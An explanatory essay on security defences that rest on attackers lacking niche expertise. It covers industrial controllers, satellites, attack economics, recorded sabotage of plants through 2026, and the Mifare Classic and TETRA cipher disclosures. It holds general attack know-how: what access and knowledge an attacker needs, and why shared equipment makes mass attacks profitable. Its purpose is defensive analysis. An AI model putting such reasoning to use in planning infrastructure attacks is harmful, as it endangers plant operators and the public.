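# Security assumptions that depended on attackers lacking niche expertise

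## What a defence by scarce expertise is

Waterworks, factories and power stations run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), computers that read sensors and control pumps, valves and motors. Many PLCs act on any correctly formatted message that reaches them over the network, so a message that means "stop the pump" stops the pump, whoever sent it. Other PLCs first check a short code attached to the message, which only someone with a secret key could have computed, and discard the message if the code is wrong. Someone who has studied both models for a year can stop a pump controlled by the first but not one controlled by the second, because studying the PLC does not reveal the key.

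The key check is a formal protection, a control that holds even against a person who knows the whole design. The first PLC has no such control. It is protected only because few strangers know its messages, and fewer know which of its pumps matters. This is an expertise barrier, a protection that exists only because few people know how a system works and that would not stop someone who did. Expertise barriers are common in industrial plants, radio networks and spacecraft. They matter more now because AI models can work through manuals, recorded traffic and machine code quickly and cheaply, and some of these barriers may have depended on that work being slow.

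### Kerckhoffs's principle and Shannon's version

Cryptographers met the problem first. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over the telegraph. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". The third is that the correspondents must be able to change the key at will. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the preface to a reprint of the English translation, Gantmann and Akhawe point out that people who quote the second requirement often forget the third. The two belong together because an army that loses a cipher machine can quickly change the key, but would have to replace every machine it owns if its security depended on a secret design.

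Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave the principle its mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used" and lacks only the key. He expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system, and gave two answers.

The first answer measures an attacker's ignorance of the system as extra key length. Suppose an interceptor cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message. The interceptor can treat the type as part of the key and search all three. If the types are equally likely, hiding the choice adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the key, which triples the search. An ordinary modern key of 128 bits multiplies the search by about 3 × 10³⁸. By this measure, obscurity adds some security, but usually very little.

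That calculation does not work for a wholly new design, because the interceptor cannot list the alternatives. Shannon's second answer covers this case. Assuming that the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, but "in the long run realistic", because one must expect any system to be found out eventually. This argument is close to decisive for a cipher that has to protect messages for decades. For a pump controller, it depends on how long outsiders take to work out the design. If they need thirty years and the owner scraps the controller after fifteen, the secrecy lasts long enough, but it does not if AI tools cut the thirty years to a month.

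Shannon's theory also deliberately excludes what Shannon called privacy systems, such as telephones that invert the frequencies of speech, where a listener needs special equipment but no key. Shannon treated these as a technological problem and assumed the enemy had any equipment that interception required. An expertise barrier is similar, but the attacker needs know-how instead of equipment.

Computer scientists adopted the principle in the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed "open design" among eight principles: a mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on "the ignorance of potential attackers". Many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it, and nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. The passage is still used in teaching, and Levchenko's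 *Principles* (2017), a set of lecture slides for a computer security course, reproduces it in full. The economic case for scarce expertise starts from a less familiar footnote to the passage. It notes that some people, especially those used to military security, accepted that a mechanism must not depend on ignorance but still wanted the design kept secret, because secrecy raises the price of an attack and the risk of detection.

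### Secret knowledge and scarce knowledge

"Security through obscurity" is the usual name for relying on a design staying hidden or little understood. The term covers both conditions, though they fail in different ways.

A defence by scarce expertise relies on few people having learned what an attack requires. Anyone may learn how a water utility's controllers exchange messages, but few do, because learning takes months and perhaps a second-hand unit to practise on, and most people have no reason to start. The defence weakens whenever learning takes less time or money, and no leak warns the plant's owner. A secret, by contrast, is known only to the few people its keeper chooses. Its protection fails if it leaks, but the keeper may notice the leak and, if the secret is a key or a password, can change it.

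*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004), a report to Congress by the US government's audit office, GAO, shows how secrecy and scarcity get confused. GAO wrote that vendors' own equipment, programs and protocols had once made it hard for outsiders to understand how control systems worked, "and therefore how to hack into them". But it also found that design and maintenance documents and communication standards were publicly available, and that former employees, vendors and support contractors around the world had inside knowledge of the same equipment. So by 2004 most of this knowledge was scarce but no longer secret.

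A proprietary protocol, a vendor's own language for communication between its devices, falls somewhere between a secret and scarce knowledge. The vendor may never publish it and may consider it a trade secret, but every unit sold contains a complete working copy in firmware that a patient buyer can study. When assessing protection against attack, it makes more sense to treat the protocol as scarce knowledge that takes a lot of work to acquire.

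### How a PLC runs a plant

A PLC works through control loops. NIST, the US standards institute, describes these in its 2023 guide to operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to the controller, which compares it with a target, the set point, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve, switch or motor. In a water tower, for example, the sensor measures the water level, and if it is below the set point, the PLC starts the pump. The loop then repeats, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

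Operators watch the process on a screen and adjust set points, and engineers load new programs from a workstation. Where a utility has many distant sites, a control centre polls them at fixed intervals, perhaps every five seconds or every minute, and sends back new set points. An industrial protocol defines the layout of the messages that carry all of this. Some messages only read a value, but others write one, which can open a valve.

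Most of these protocols date from a time when checking the sender seemed pointless. NIST notes that early operational technology was isolated and used specialised hardware and proprietary protocols. On a closed network inside a fence, anyone able to send a message had already got past the gate, so physical access control in effect served as authentication. GAO similarly describes the older security worries as mainly physical ones about sabotage on site and misuse of the facilities.

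The hardware would often have ruled out cryptography anyway. Controllers use cheap processors chosen for one task, and in 2004 GAO found devices still running on the Intel 8088, a chip from the late 1970s. Operating needs also discouraged security measures, because a chemical process often cannot tolerate a locked account or a reboot as an office can. GAO reported that plants avoided strong passwords partly because a password might slow an operator down in an emergency, and that shared passwords, factory-set passwords and no password at all were common.

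Long lifetimes then kept the old choices in place. NIST puts the life of office technology at three to five years and that of operational technology at 10 to 15 years, sometimes more. Owners have to plan outages days or weeks ahead and test each software change thoroughly before installing it. Meanwhile, they kept using protocols that assumed an isolated network, but connected their closed networks to company networks, and through them to the internet, for remote maintenance and live production data.

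None of these reasons is obscurity, and nobody seems to have chosen attackers' ignorance as a defence. Scarce expertise probably mattered more afterwards, because it made the missing authentication tolerable. An InformationWeek article from the period, *Industrial Controls Susceptible To Attacks*, reflects this attitude. Covering a report by the British Columbia Institute of Technology and PA Consulting, it called industrial control systems "largely immune to network attacks" because of their proprietary technology, and warned that this was ending.

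MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as saying that secure versions of industrial protocols have been available "for over two decades". In February 2026 CISA published a guide to why plants seldom use them. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, many operators whom CISA interviewed thought that securing a protocol meant encrypting everything. But the PLC that checks for a key needs only a signature, which proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Without encryption to hide the contents, an eavesdropper could read every command the PLC receives but still could not forge one.

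### How operators command a satellite

A satellite system has a space segment, the spacecraft in orbit, and a ground segment, the stations and control software on Earth. Operators prepare commands at a control centre, and a ground station sends them up by radio. A satellite in low orbit is in view of any one station for only about ten minutes at a time, so operators often upload a batch of commands for the on-board computer to carry out later. A geostationary satellite stays in view all day. The spacecraft sends back telemetry, measurements that operators use to judge its health.

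A receiver on the satellite recovers the message. Before the computer acts on it, a decoder checks at least that the message carries the satellite's identifier and that noise has not corrupted it. Neither check needs a secret. A checksum catches accidental errors, but anyone who knows the formula can compute a correct one for a forged command. The satellite can tell its operator's commands from a stranger's only if they carry an authentication code made with a key.

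So a satellite without authentication is in the same position as the first PLC, with a radio link in place of the cable. An operator can restrict access to a control room, but any transmitter with enough power, on the right frequency and aimed at the right spot, can reach the satellite's receiver.

### What an attacker needs

An attacker who wants to harm a specialised system may need up to four things. Access is a way to deliver messages to the device. Interface knowledge is knowing how to exchange valid messages with it. Implementation knowledge is knowing how its firmware works, including its bugs. Process knowledge is knowing how the plant or spacecraft behaves, and so what a command would do to it.

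| Need | At a plant | On a satellite | Can a formal protection withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A route into the control network | A strong enough transmitter, or a way into the ground segment | On a network, largely. On the air, no |
| Interface knowledge | The layout of the PLC's messages | The layout of the spacecraft's commands | No, but without the key the knowledge is not enough |
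| Implementation knowledge | How the PLC's firmware handles a message | How the flight software handles a command | Only in part |
| Process knowledge | Which pump feeds which tank, and what follows if it stops | How the craft turns, charges and keeps its temperature | No |

Formal protection works for the first two rows. It can keep strangers off a network and make a correctly formatted message useless without a key. It does much less for the third row. A vendor can encrypt its firmware, but the device has to decrypt the code to run it, so the key sits inside a product that attackers can buy. No key can protect the fourth row, because pumps and batteries follow the same physics for everyone.

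Attackers do not always need all four kinds of knowledge. If a PLC accepts any command it receives, an attacker can use ordinary commands without understanding the firmware. Implementation knowledge becomes important once the owner adds a key check, because an attacker without the key then has to look for a flaw in the software that does the checking. An attacker who can write values into a PLC but lacks the process knowledge to tell whether a value is a tank level or a count of bottles can probably still cause a stoppage. Causing a particular accident and hiding it from the operators takes much more process knowledge.

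An insider may already have all the expertise an attack requires, and a defence by scarce expertise does not stop someone who learned it at work. GAO describes a case in Australia in 2000 in which a former employee of a software company, turned down for a job with the local government, reportedly used a radio transmitter on as many as 46 occasions to get into the controls of a sewage system. About 264,000 gallons of raw sewage ended up in rivers and parks.

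Some kinds of knowledge are also more reusable than others. CISA (2025) and partner agencies warned that attackers on operational technology target particular products rather than particular organisations, because one weakness works on many victims. An attacker can therefore reuse interface and implementation knowledge of a popular controller at many sites. Much process knowledge applies to only one site, so the attacker has to gather it again for the next.

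Security evaluators already rate an attacker's expertise separately from other resources. JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, a rating method for certifying chip cards, has separate factors for expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, equipment and time. Industrial standards go further and include scarce expertise in the definition of adequate protection. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles*, a paper from an industry alliance, explains that the ISA/IEC 62443 series, the main standard for industrial control security, sorts protection into levels by the attacker each should stop. One level covers attackers with simple means, low resources and "generic skills". The next covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and skills specific to industrial control. Waterfall Security's *The Essential Guide To ISA IEC 62443*, from a company that sells network protection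 to industrial sites, numbers these levels 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and advises owners to secure a site to whatever level they find acceptable. An owner who stops at level 2 is assuming, among other things, that the likely attackers lack industrial control skills.

### The assumptions at issue

NIST advises organisations not to rely on "security by obscurity", but owners and designers have relied on at least five forms of it.

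- Outsiders will not learn old industrial protocols. Many of these have public specifications, so the barrier is unfamiliarity and lack of interest.
- Outsiders cannot learn a proprietary industrial system, because the vendor publishes neither the protocol nor the workings of its engineering software.
- Nobody can attack a radio cipher without seeing it. The designers of some police radio and mobile phone systems used keys but kept the algorithm itself confidential, which meets Kerckhoffs's third requirement and breaks the second.
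- Flaws in undocumented firmware will stay buried, because vendors ship it as machine code and few people can read machine code for an unusual processor.
- Satellites are out of reach. Here unusual protocols and one-off designs combine with the cost of a transmitter that can reach orbit.

The last of these is only partly about knowledge. Antennas stay scarce even when expertise becomes easier to get, although an intruder who gets into the operator's ground network can use the operator's antenna.

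## The case that scarce expertise kept attackers out

All five assumptions treat outsiders' ignorance as protection, and there is a serious argument that it worked for industrial plants. Many groups have wanted to damage plants, and a fair number have entered their networks, but few have broken any machinery. Waterfall Security counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. In Waterfall's earlier annual counts, most such cases were ransomware that stopped production without the intruder commanding a machine, so deliberate attacks on a physical process are probably much rarer.

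Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* states the case most plainly. It argues that many attackers want to destroy a plant but few know how, which is why so little damage occurs. Knowing how "takes years in an industry", and few attackers have spent those years.

There is good evidence that some attackers want to damage industrial systems. On 29 December 2025 intruders attacked 30 wind and solar sites in Poland, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million people. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, called the attacks purely destructive and compared them to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), but the heat and electricity stayed on. In November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers got into one make of programmable logic controller (PLC) at sites around the world. The most notable thing they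 did was deface the operators' screens, according to the *Unitronics Defacement Campaign* (2024) entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks.

Cato Networks, which sells network security, saw something similar in internet traffic. Help Net Security reports that between September and November 2025 Cato counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read values from controllers at 14,426 addresses, while all the attempts to write a value came from one machine. Some of the read requests presumably came from researchers who never intended to write anything, so the ratio overstates how much a lack of expertise held people back.

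### What an attack costs

Saltzer and Schroeder's footnote about secrecy raising the price of an attack becomes more exact as an inequality. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth G to the attacker. Learning how to do it costs L, and carrying it out costs E. The attack pays when

p × G > L + E

G can be something other than money, such as publicity for an activist group or, for a government, several years' delay to a rival's weapons programme. The figures below are invented and serve only to show how the terms interact.

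| Target | G | p | E | L | Expected result, p × G − E − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small waterworks | $50,000 | 0.2 | $2,000 | $100,000 | −$92,000 |
| One large refinery | $5,000,000 | 0.2 | $50,000 | $400,000 | +$550,000 |

Only the refinery is worth attacking, even though it is harder to learn and harder to attack. The waterworks is safe, although its owner has done nothing to protect it and an attack would cost only $2,000 to carry out. Nearly all of its safety comes from L. If L fell from $100,000 to $5,000, attacking it would bring an expected $3,000.

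The number of targets matters as much as size. An attacker who can reuse the same knowledge at many similar waterworks pays L once and expects to net $8,000 from each, so the attack becomes profitable at the thirteenth site. This assumes that all the knowledge carries over. Suppose instead that the attacker can reuse $80,000 of learning about the controller but must spend another $20,000 learning the pumps and tanks at each site. Each site then costs $22,000 and brings an expected $10,000, so the attacker expects to lose another $12,000 with every site added.

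Attackers can spend less by skipping the process knowledge and just stopping whatever the controller runs. If this works half the time and each success is worth $10,000, each site brings in an average of $3,000 after the cost of execution, and the attack becomes profitable at the twenty-seventh site. Under the inequality, we should therefore expect crude attacks on many sites that share equipment, careful attacks on a few very valuable ones, and very little in between. Scarce expertise gives the most protection to small plants with unusual designs.

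Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, then at Microsoft Research, made a related argument about ordinary internet crime in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Nearly every internet user has some weakness that an attacker could exploit, yet most come to no harm in a given year. They argue that a criminal who attacks in bulk has to make a profit overall, after counting the many people on whom a trick fails. Some people use their dog's name as a password, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

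An attack can therefore be technically easy and still never happen, because too few attempts succeed, the average victim has too little to take, too many criminals are after the same victims, or another attack pays better. The last reason matters most for industrial plants. Ransomware on a factory's office computers makes money and requires no knowledge of pumps, so a criminal has little reason to learn about pumps even where an industrial attack would make a small profit.

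Florêncio and Herley modelled criminals who want money from many victims. A government that wants to shut down one particular plant does not need a good average return, so their argument is no reason to think that plant is safe.

### When keeping quiet helps

Owners and vendors can also keep expertise scarce by not publishing what they know. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire asked when that is wise. Swire wanted to reconcile the cryptographers' saying that there is no security through obscurity with the soldiers' saying that loose lips sink ships. The paper proposes estimating separately how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Publishing a cipher helps defenders a lot, because reviewers find its faults, and helps attackers little, because they would have worked it out anyway, whereas publishing a convoy's position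 mostly helps attackers.

The first of these effects depends on how often attackers can try. A concealed trap on a path may well catch the first person to walk it, but it is much less useful against someone who can walk the path a thousand times unharmed, learn from each attempt and tell others. Swire thought computer security usually resembles the second situation, which is why hiding a design tends to do little for mass-market software.

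Industrial plants fall on both sides of that line. A popular PLC is like mass-market software, because an attacker can buy one and experiment on it at home for as long as it takes. The layout of a particular waterworks is closer to the path with the trap, because an attacker cannot buy a copy of the plant to practise on, and each attempt on the real one risks discovery. This matches what the inequality gives for reusable and site-specific knowledge.

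Swire's second effect also favours some secrecy in industry. Disclosure helps defenders only if they act on it, and a plant may have to wait months for an outage before it can install a fix, while attackers can use what they read the same day. This is a stronger argument for delaying publication until owners can respond than for never publishing, because owners who don't hear of a flaw won't fix it.

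### The record of attacks on physical processes

The attacks that reached deepest into an industrial or scientific process needed a great deal of knowledge. The oldest known one, now called fast16, came to light only in April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers at the security company SentinelOne found the sabotage software, which has components dating from 2005. It spread through a facility's Windows computers and slightly altered the results of engineering simulations. Because it aimed to infect the whole facility, an engineer who repeated a calculation on a second machine would have got the same wrong answer.

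Researchers at Symantec, another security vendor, then worked out which simulations it altered. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by the Russian vendor's industrial security team, summarises their results. The software altered only simulations of explosions and compression, and only at densities that fit the core of a nuclear weapon. Its makers also kept adding support for other versions of the simulation programs, which suggests somebody was using it. Whoever paid for this had to hire people who understood both malware and bomb design, and it is hard to see who besides a state would have valued the result enough to do so.

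Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of uranium centrifuges in Iran while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of them. Its developers needed to understand the controllers and know what speeds a centrifuge can survive.

The 2017 Triton attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia failed. It targeted the plant's safety controllers, separate computers that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. FireEye, the security company that investigated, concluded that the attackers had worked out an unpublished vendor protocol and had probably tested their tools on equipment that is hard to obtain. They still made a mistake. The safety controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led its engineers to the intrusion. Even a well-funded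 team that had put great effort into learning the system was far from certain to succeed.

Malware built for industrial control systems is rare. In July 2024 Dragos, which sells industrial security software and services, described the newly found FrostyGoop as the ninth such family, 14 years after the discovery of Stuxnet. Such counts are a poor measure of how scarce expertise is, though people often cite them as evidence, because an attacker who uses the vendor's own engineering software or a controller's ordinary menus leaves no malware to count. In a 2026 campaign in the United States, which officials believe to be Iranian, attackers connected to PLCs with legitimate vendor software, copied project files and falsified what operators saw on their screens, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT.

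#### Two attacks on Israel in 2026

Supporters of the expertise view often cite ZionSiphon, malware that Darktrace, a network monitoring vendor, found and analysed in 2026. Its code refers to Israeli water treatment and desalination plants and includes a function whose name refers to raising chlorine levels. The malware does not work, because a mistake in its check for whether it is running in Israel makes it delete itself. Even without that mistake, the chlorine function would only add text to a configuration file, and the code for communicating with controllers is incomplete. The code that copies the malware to USB sticks is much better developed.

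Analysts disagree on how close it came to doing damage. Darktrace thought a working version could do significant damage. SecurityWeek judged that its changes would be unlikely to have any effect in a real plant. DomainTools Investigations' *Threat Intelligence Report*, from a company that sells internet intelligence, finds a coherent picture of how desalination works but no sign that the authors knew what the values in a real controller did. In terms of the table of attackers' needs, they had a little general process knowledge and almost none of the interface knowledge they would have needed to use it.

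The other case is an Israeli food plant. Cooling Post's trade news report *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* describes how refrigeration engineers went there in May 2026 because the cold rooms were warming up. They expected a mechanical fault but found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers and changed the login, locking them out. On the older of two refrigeration systems, the intruder had only altered targets and safety limits, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the intruder had also wiped the controller's configuration and changed settings so that the plant vented its refrigerant and destroyed three compressors. The engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel to rebuild the program. No malware ran on the controllers.

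Profero, the security firm that handled the response, attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, which it considers a front for the Iranian state. Kaspersky ICS CERT thought the attackers showed "a considerable understanding" of how industrial refrigeration works and of its safety weaknesses. Help Net Security treats domain knowledge as the whole difference between this attack and ZionSiphon.

The comparison is useful because the attacks were similar in many other ways. Both targeted Israel in the same year, during a war with Iran, so the attackers had motive and probably little fear of retaliation. But these are only two cases. ZionSiphon may be an early draft by capable people, or a fake meant to frighten; the title of the DomainTools analysis raises the question of whether it was a psychological operation. Investigators inferred the food plant attacker's understanding mostly from the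 damage, and someone who changes everything within reach will sometimes destroy a machine by luck. The lockout and the altered alarm limits make luck less likely here, so I think, with moderate confidence, that the attacker had real expertise.

At the food plant, too, the scarce thing was the combination of refrigeration knowledge and intrusion skill. Many thousands of people know that liquid refrigerant ruins a compressor, because they learn it as part of the trade, but few of them break into networks, and few intruders have ever talked to them. A government can hire both kinds of people, so the barrier is much lower for it than for a lone activist.

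#### Kaspersky's reading

Kaspersky ICS CERT reviewed attacks disclosed in the second quarter of 2026 and found that many recent attempts on industrial equipment look "either timid, lazy, or clumsy". It contrasted the attackers with the makers of fast16 and expects AI tools to close the skill gap soon. It cites an unsuccessful intrusion in Mexico as a first sign of this. In that case, a language model pointed the attacker towards a water utility's control network. The review implicitly takes the expertise view, because it treats skill as what separates today's attackers from those of 2005.

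However, Evgeny Goncharov, who heads the same team, said in an early 2026 Kaspersky statement on manufacturing that attackers were realising that targeting industrial equipment "is not rocket science". The two remarks are consistent if he meant stopping a factory, which takes far less process knowledge than damaging a specific machine in a specific way. Evidence that attackers lack the skill for such damage is of little use to an owner judging the risk of a costly stoppage.

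### Other explanations for the rarity

Few attacks have caused physical damage, but that alone does not show that a lack of expertise held attackers back, because at least four other factors would produce the same small number.

Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington told TechTarget that organised criminals want money and have little interest in hurting people, which is bad for business. This lack of motive could by itself explain nearly all of the absence of criminal attacks. By Florêncio and Herley's reasoning, a criminal with an easier source of income would leave industrial plants alone even if the knowledge were easy to get. The absence of criminal sabotage is therefore poor evidence for an expertise barrier, and the useful evidence comes from groups that plainly wanted to destroy something.

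Deterrence may also hold states back, because the victim could respond in kind, as TechTarget suggests. If so, attacks should appear where that restraint has broken down, and to some extent they do. Insurance Journal's *Iran Wiped 50 Israeli Firms' Data, Hacked Cameras, Official Says* (2026) reports that Iran-linked hackers had destroyed the data of more than 50 small Israeli companies since the war began. Iran's energy minister said the same week that a cyberattack by the United States and Israel had damaged water and electricity facilities.

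But deterrence cannot be the full explanation in that war. Yossi Karadi, head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said that Iran had not disrupted energy grids, banks or hospitals. Karadi has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the attackers wiped the systems they could reach and either failed to reach more important ones or did not know how to damage them.

Good network design explains some failed attacks well, because an attacker's expertise does not matter if they cannot reach the controllers. SANS, which sells security training, concluded from Dragos's 2026 report that intruders moved from entry to effect quickly in networks without internal divisions and slowly in networks with them. Sweden's minister for civil defence credited built-in protection for the failure of an attack on a Swedish heat plant in spring 2025. In these cases a formal protection, or something close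 to it, worked. But network design does not explain why attackers did little with the many controllers they reached directly over the internet.

Attacks are under-reported because victims often say nothing and investigators are slow. The second Polish report, CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, adds a same-day attack on a smaller heat plant serving 50,000 residents. The first report left it out because the analysis took more than three months. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), victims publicly confirmed 163 incidents at industrial organisations in that quarter, most of which did not involve machinery. The overview also reports that Poland's security service disclosed only in May 2026 that intruders had breached water treatment works in five towns during 2025.

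Some attacks are harder to keep secret than others. Spoiled food in hundreds of shops or a burst water main is hard to conceal, but sabotage that looks like bad luck is easy to miss, and fast16 went unexplained for two decades. Kaspersky's team asks whether comparable tools are in use today, which only the agencies that would run them can answer. Experts would have built any such tools, so the hidden cases would raise the estimate of how much skilled attackers do without weakening the claim that unskilled attackers rarely break anything.

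### A test from October 2026

The refrigeration attacks that began in France in October 2026 are the hardest recent case for the expertise view to explain. On the night of 11 October, attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of supermarkets and made the units warm up. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) collected early press reports, which gave about 300 shops in one retail group and fewer than 100 in another. The French authorities later put the total at about 700 sites, with at least 15 fires and damage in the tens of millions of euros (Cluley, 2026, *Iranian hackers turned up the heat on French supermarket freezers, says France*). France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacker group, has also claimed responsibility (DomainTools Investigations, 2026, *European Refrigeration Systems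 Cyber Sabotage*).

A second wave followed on the night of 1 November. *The Cold Chain on Fire*, by the French security vendor Sekoia, which had watched the attacks through decoy controllers, counts around a dozen affected countries. The same night, someone set the target temperature of the cold rooms at three French blood service sites absurdly high, but staff intervened before the change took effect.

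Waterfall counted 57 attacks in all of 2025, but attackers hit 700 sites in one night, so a small number of attacks can still do a great deal of damage. Deterrence also failed. Associated Press' *France Blames Iran for a Cyberattack That Heated Supermarket Refrigerators* (2026) reports that France responded by summoning the ambassador and seeking European sanctions, which may not worry a government already at war.

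The inequality explains this case better than the claim that ability is rare. Supermarket refrigerators are small targets, and attacking one shop would never justify the effort of learning about its controllers. But many of the shops in France ran controllers from the same manufacturer, on old software, and every refrigerator does roughly the same job. The attackers had to learn almost nothing specific to each shop, and they could use the rest of what they learned at hundreds of shops. They did not need the knowledge that the food plant's intruder showed, because anyone can guess that food spoils in a warm freezer.

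Scarce expertise therefore protects a small plant only while its equipment and its process are both unusual. Many plants have an unusual process, but far fewer have unusual equipment, since most owners buy their controllers from the same few manufacturers. Dragos reports that several groups are now also stealing configuration files and alarm data to learn how particular plants work. Its researchers say this removes "the last practical barrier" between having access and causing physical harm. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to overstate the threat, and attackers can copy a plant's files without understanding them. Still, the thefts suggest that a lack of process knowledge had been holding attackers back.

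## The case that scarce expertise was never a defence

Many security researchers doubt that a lack of expertise ever kept attackers out. They point out that small teams reverse-engineered many closed systems long before language models could help. On this view, attacks on specialised equipment stayed rare because few people wanted to carry them out or could reach the equipment, and those who wanted to could have learned what they needed.

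Critics also argue, more damagingly, that obscurity mostly kept the wrong people ignorant. A researcher who would report a flaw to the manufacturer often needs documents, permission or legal cover, which the manufacturer can refuse if the system is closed, but an intelligence service needs none of these. Meanwhile, owners keep buying the equipment because nobody is in a position to tell them what is wrong with it.

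### A secret cipher on a billion cards

The Mifare Classic is a contactless smart card that dates from the mid-1990s. It stores small amounts of data, such as travel credit or a staff number, and releases the data only after the card and the reader have each proved that they know the same key. The cipher used for this proof, Crypto-1, was a trade secret of the manufacturer, NXP, and its keys were only 48 bits long. *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008), a press release from Radboud University in the Netherlands, whose researchers broke the card, puts sales at around a billion. Transport systems in the Netherlands, London and Hong Kong used the card, and many companies used it to control entry to buildings.

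In December 2007 two German researchers, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz, announced at a hackers' conference in Berlin that they had reconstructed the cipher by studying the circuits on the chip. They withheld some of the details. A group of six staff and five students at Radboud then reconstructed it from the card's behaviour alone, although they had been in touch with the Germans and built on their results. On 7 March 2008 the group found that it could recover keys without expensive equipment. It demonstrated this by cloning an entry card for its own university building.

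Keeping Crypto-1 secret had protected its short, 48-bit key. Anyone who knew the cipher could try all 2⁴⁸ keys, about 280 trillion, and the Dutch research organisation TNO estimated in February 2008 that this would take around nine hours on advanced equipment. At the same speed, trying all 128-bit keys would take about 10²¹ years. With a longer key and a sound public cipher, security would not have depended on a secret design, as Kerckhoffs recommended. Crypto-1 also had flaws that made the search unnecessary. Radboud University later reported that, after a brief exchange with a genuine reader, computing the key took less than a second.

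As far as the public record shows, Crypto-1 stayed secret for more than ten years, but others may have understood it earlier. According to SecureIDNews' *Dutch researchers publish Mifare hack*, the researchers pointed out that clones of the chip had been on the market since 2004. The clones suggest that the design had left NXP's control at least three years before the cards' owners learned that this mattered. They don't prove that criminals could forge cards by 2004, because a factory can copy a circuit without understanding the cipher in it.

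#### The court case

The group told the Dutch government on the day of the discovery and NXP two days later, and it held back the details. In June it sent NXP the article it planned to publish in October. In early July NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication. Radboud University (2008) reported that the judge refused on 18 July because publishing scientific results falls under freedom of expression and society needs to hear about a product's shortcomings to act on them. The judge also thought the university had acted with due care. Silicon Semiconductor, a trade news site, quotes the court as holding that NXP's damage came from making and selling a flawed chip, not from the article.

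NXP's worry was still reasonable. It told Out-Law, a legal news site, that some users would need years to change their systems, and Swire's model favours delay in that situation. NXP had already introduced a successor card, Mifare Plus, to help customers move, according to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*. London began issuing its Oyster travel cards on a different chip about two years later. Other owners were much slower. Hotels and offices were still using a Chinese-made compatible chip in 2024, when a researcher at the security company Quarkslab found an undocumented master key in it.

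### Police radio

TETRA is a radio standard for police, ambulance crews, armed forces and some industrial operators. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, adopted it in 1995, and more than 100 countries use it. Anyone could read the standard, but only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement could see its encryption algorithms, according to journalist Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*.

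There were four of these algorithms, and customers got different ones depending on who they were. Zetter's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* describes TEA2 as reserved for European police, military and emergency services, and TEA3 as essentially its export version. TEA1 and the little-used TEA4 went to commercial users, including critical infrastructure operators.

Nobody had published a serious study of TETRA in more than twenty years when Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels of the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue extracted its algorithms from a radio. The non-profit foundation NLnet funded the work through a European Commission programme. The researchers found five vulnerabilities, which they named TETRA:BURST. According to NLnet (2023), these allowed an outsider to decrypt traffic in real time, insert messages and identify users. The researchers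 spent a year and a half telling manufacturers and users in confidence, then published the technical details in August 2023.

The most serious flaw was in TEA1, which takes an 80-bit key but shortens it internally so much that an ordinary computer can try every possibility in minutes. Midnight Blue called this a backdoor. ETSI rejected the word and said export controls had determined the encryption's strength. Either way, the people who designed TEA1 must have known about the shortened key in 1995, but a utility that bought TEA1 radios had no way to find out until 2023. If the algorithm had been public, any competent cryptographer could have warned the utility within days.

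ETSI remained confident after the first private warnings. In November 2022, while the confidential disclosure was still under way, it announced additional algorithms, and the chair of its TETRA committee, Brian Murgatroyd, cited the European Parliament's own TETRA network as a setting where a security compromise is "unthinkable". Dark Reading, a security news site, called what followed a complete reversal. ETSI at first disputed the findings, but in October 2023 its committee agreed unanimously to publish all seven algorithms, old and new, along with the specifications for authentication and key management. ETSI (2023) explained that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s, and that public scrutiny lets people find flaws before a technology is in wide use. Outside cryptographers soon began studying the published material, and *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode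 1* (2024) examines TEA3.

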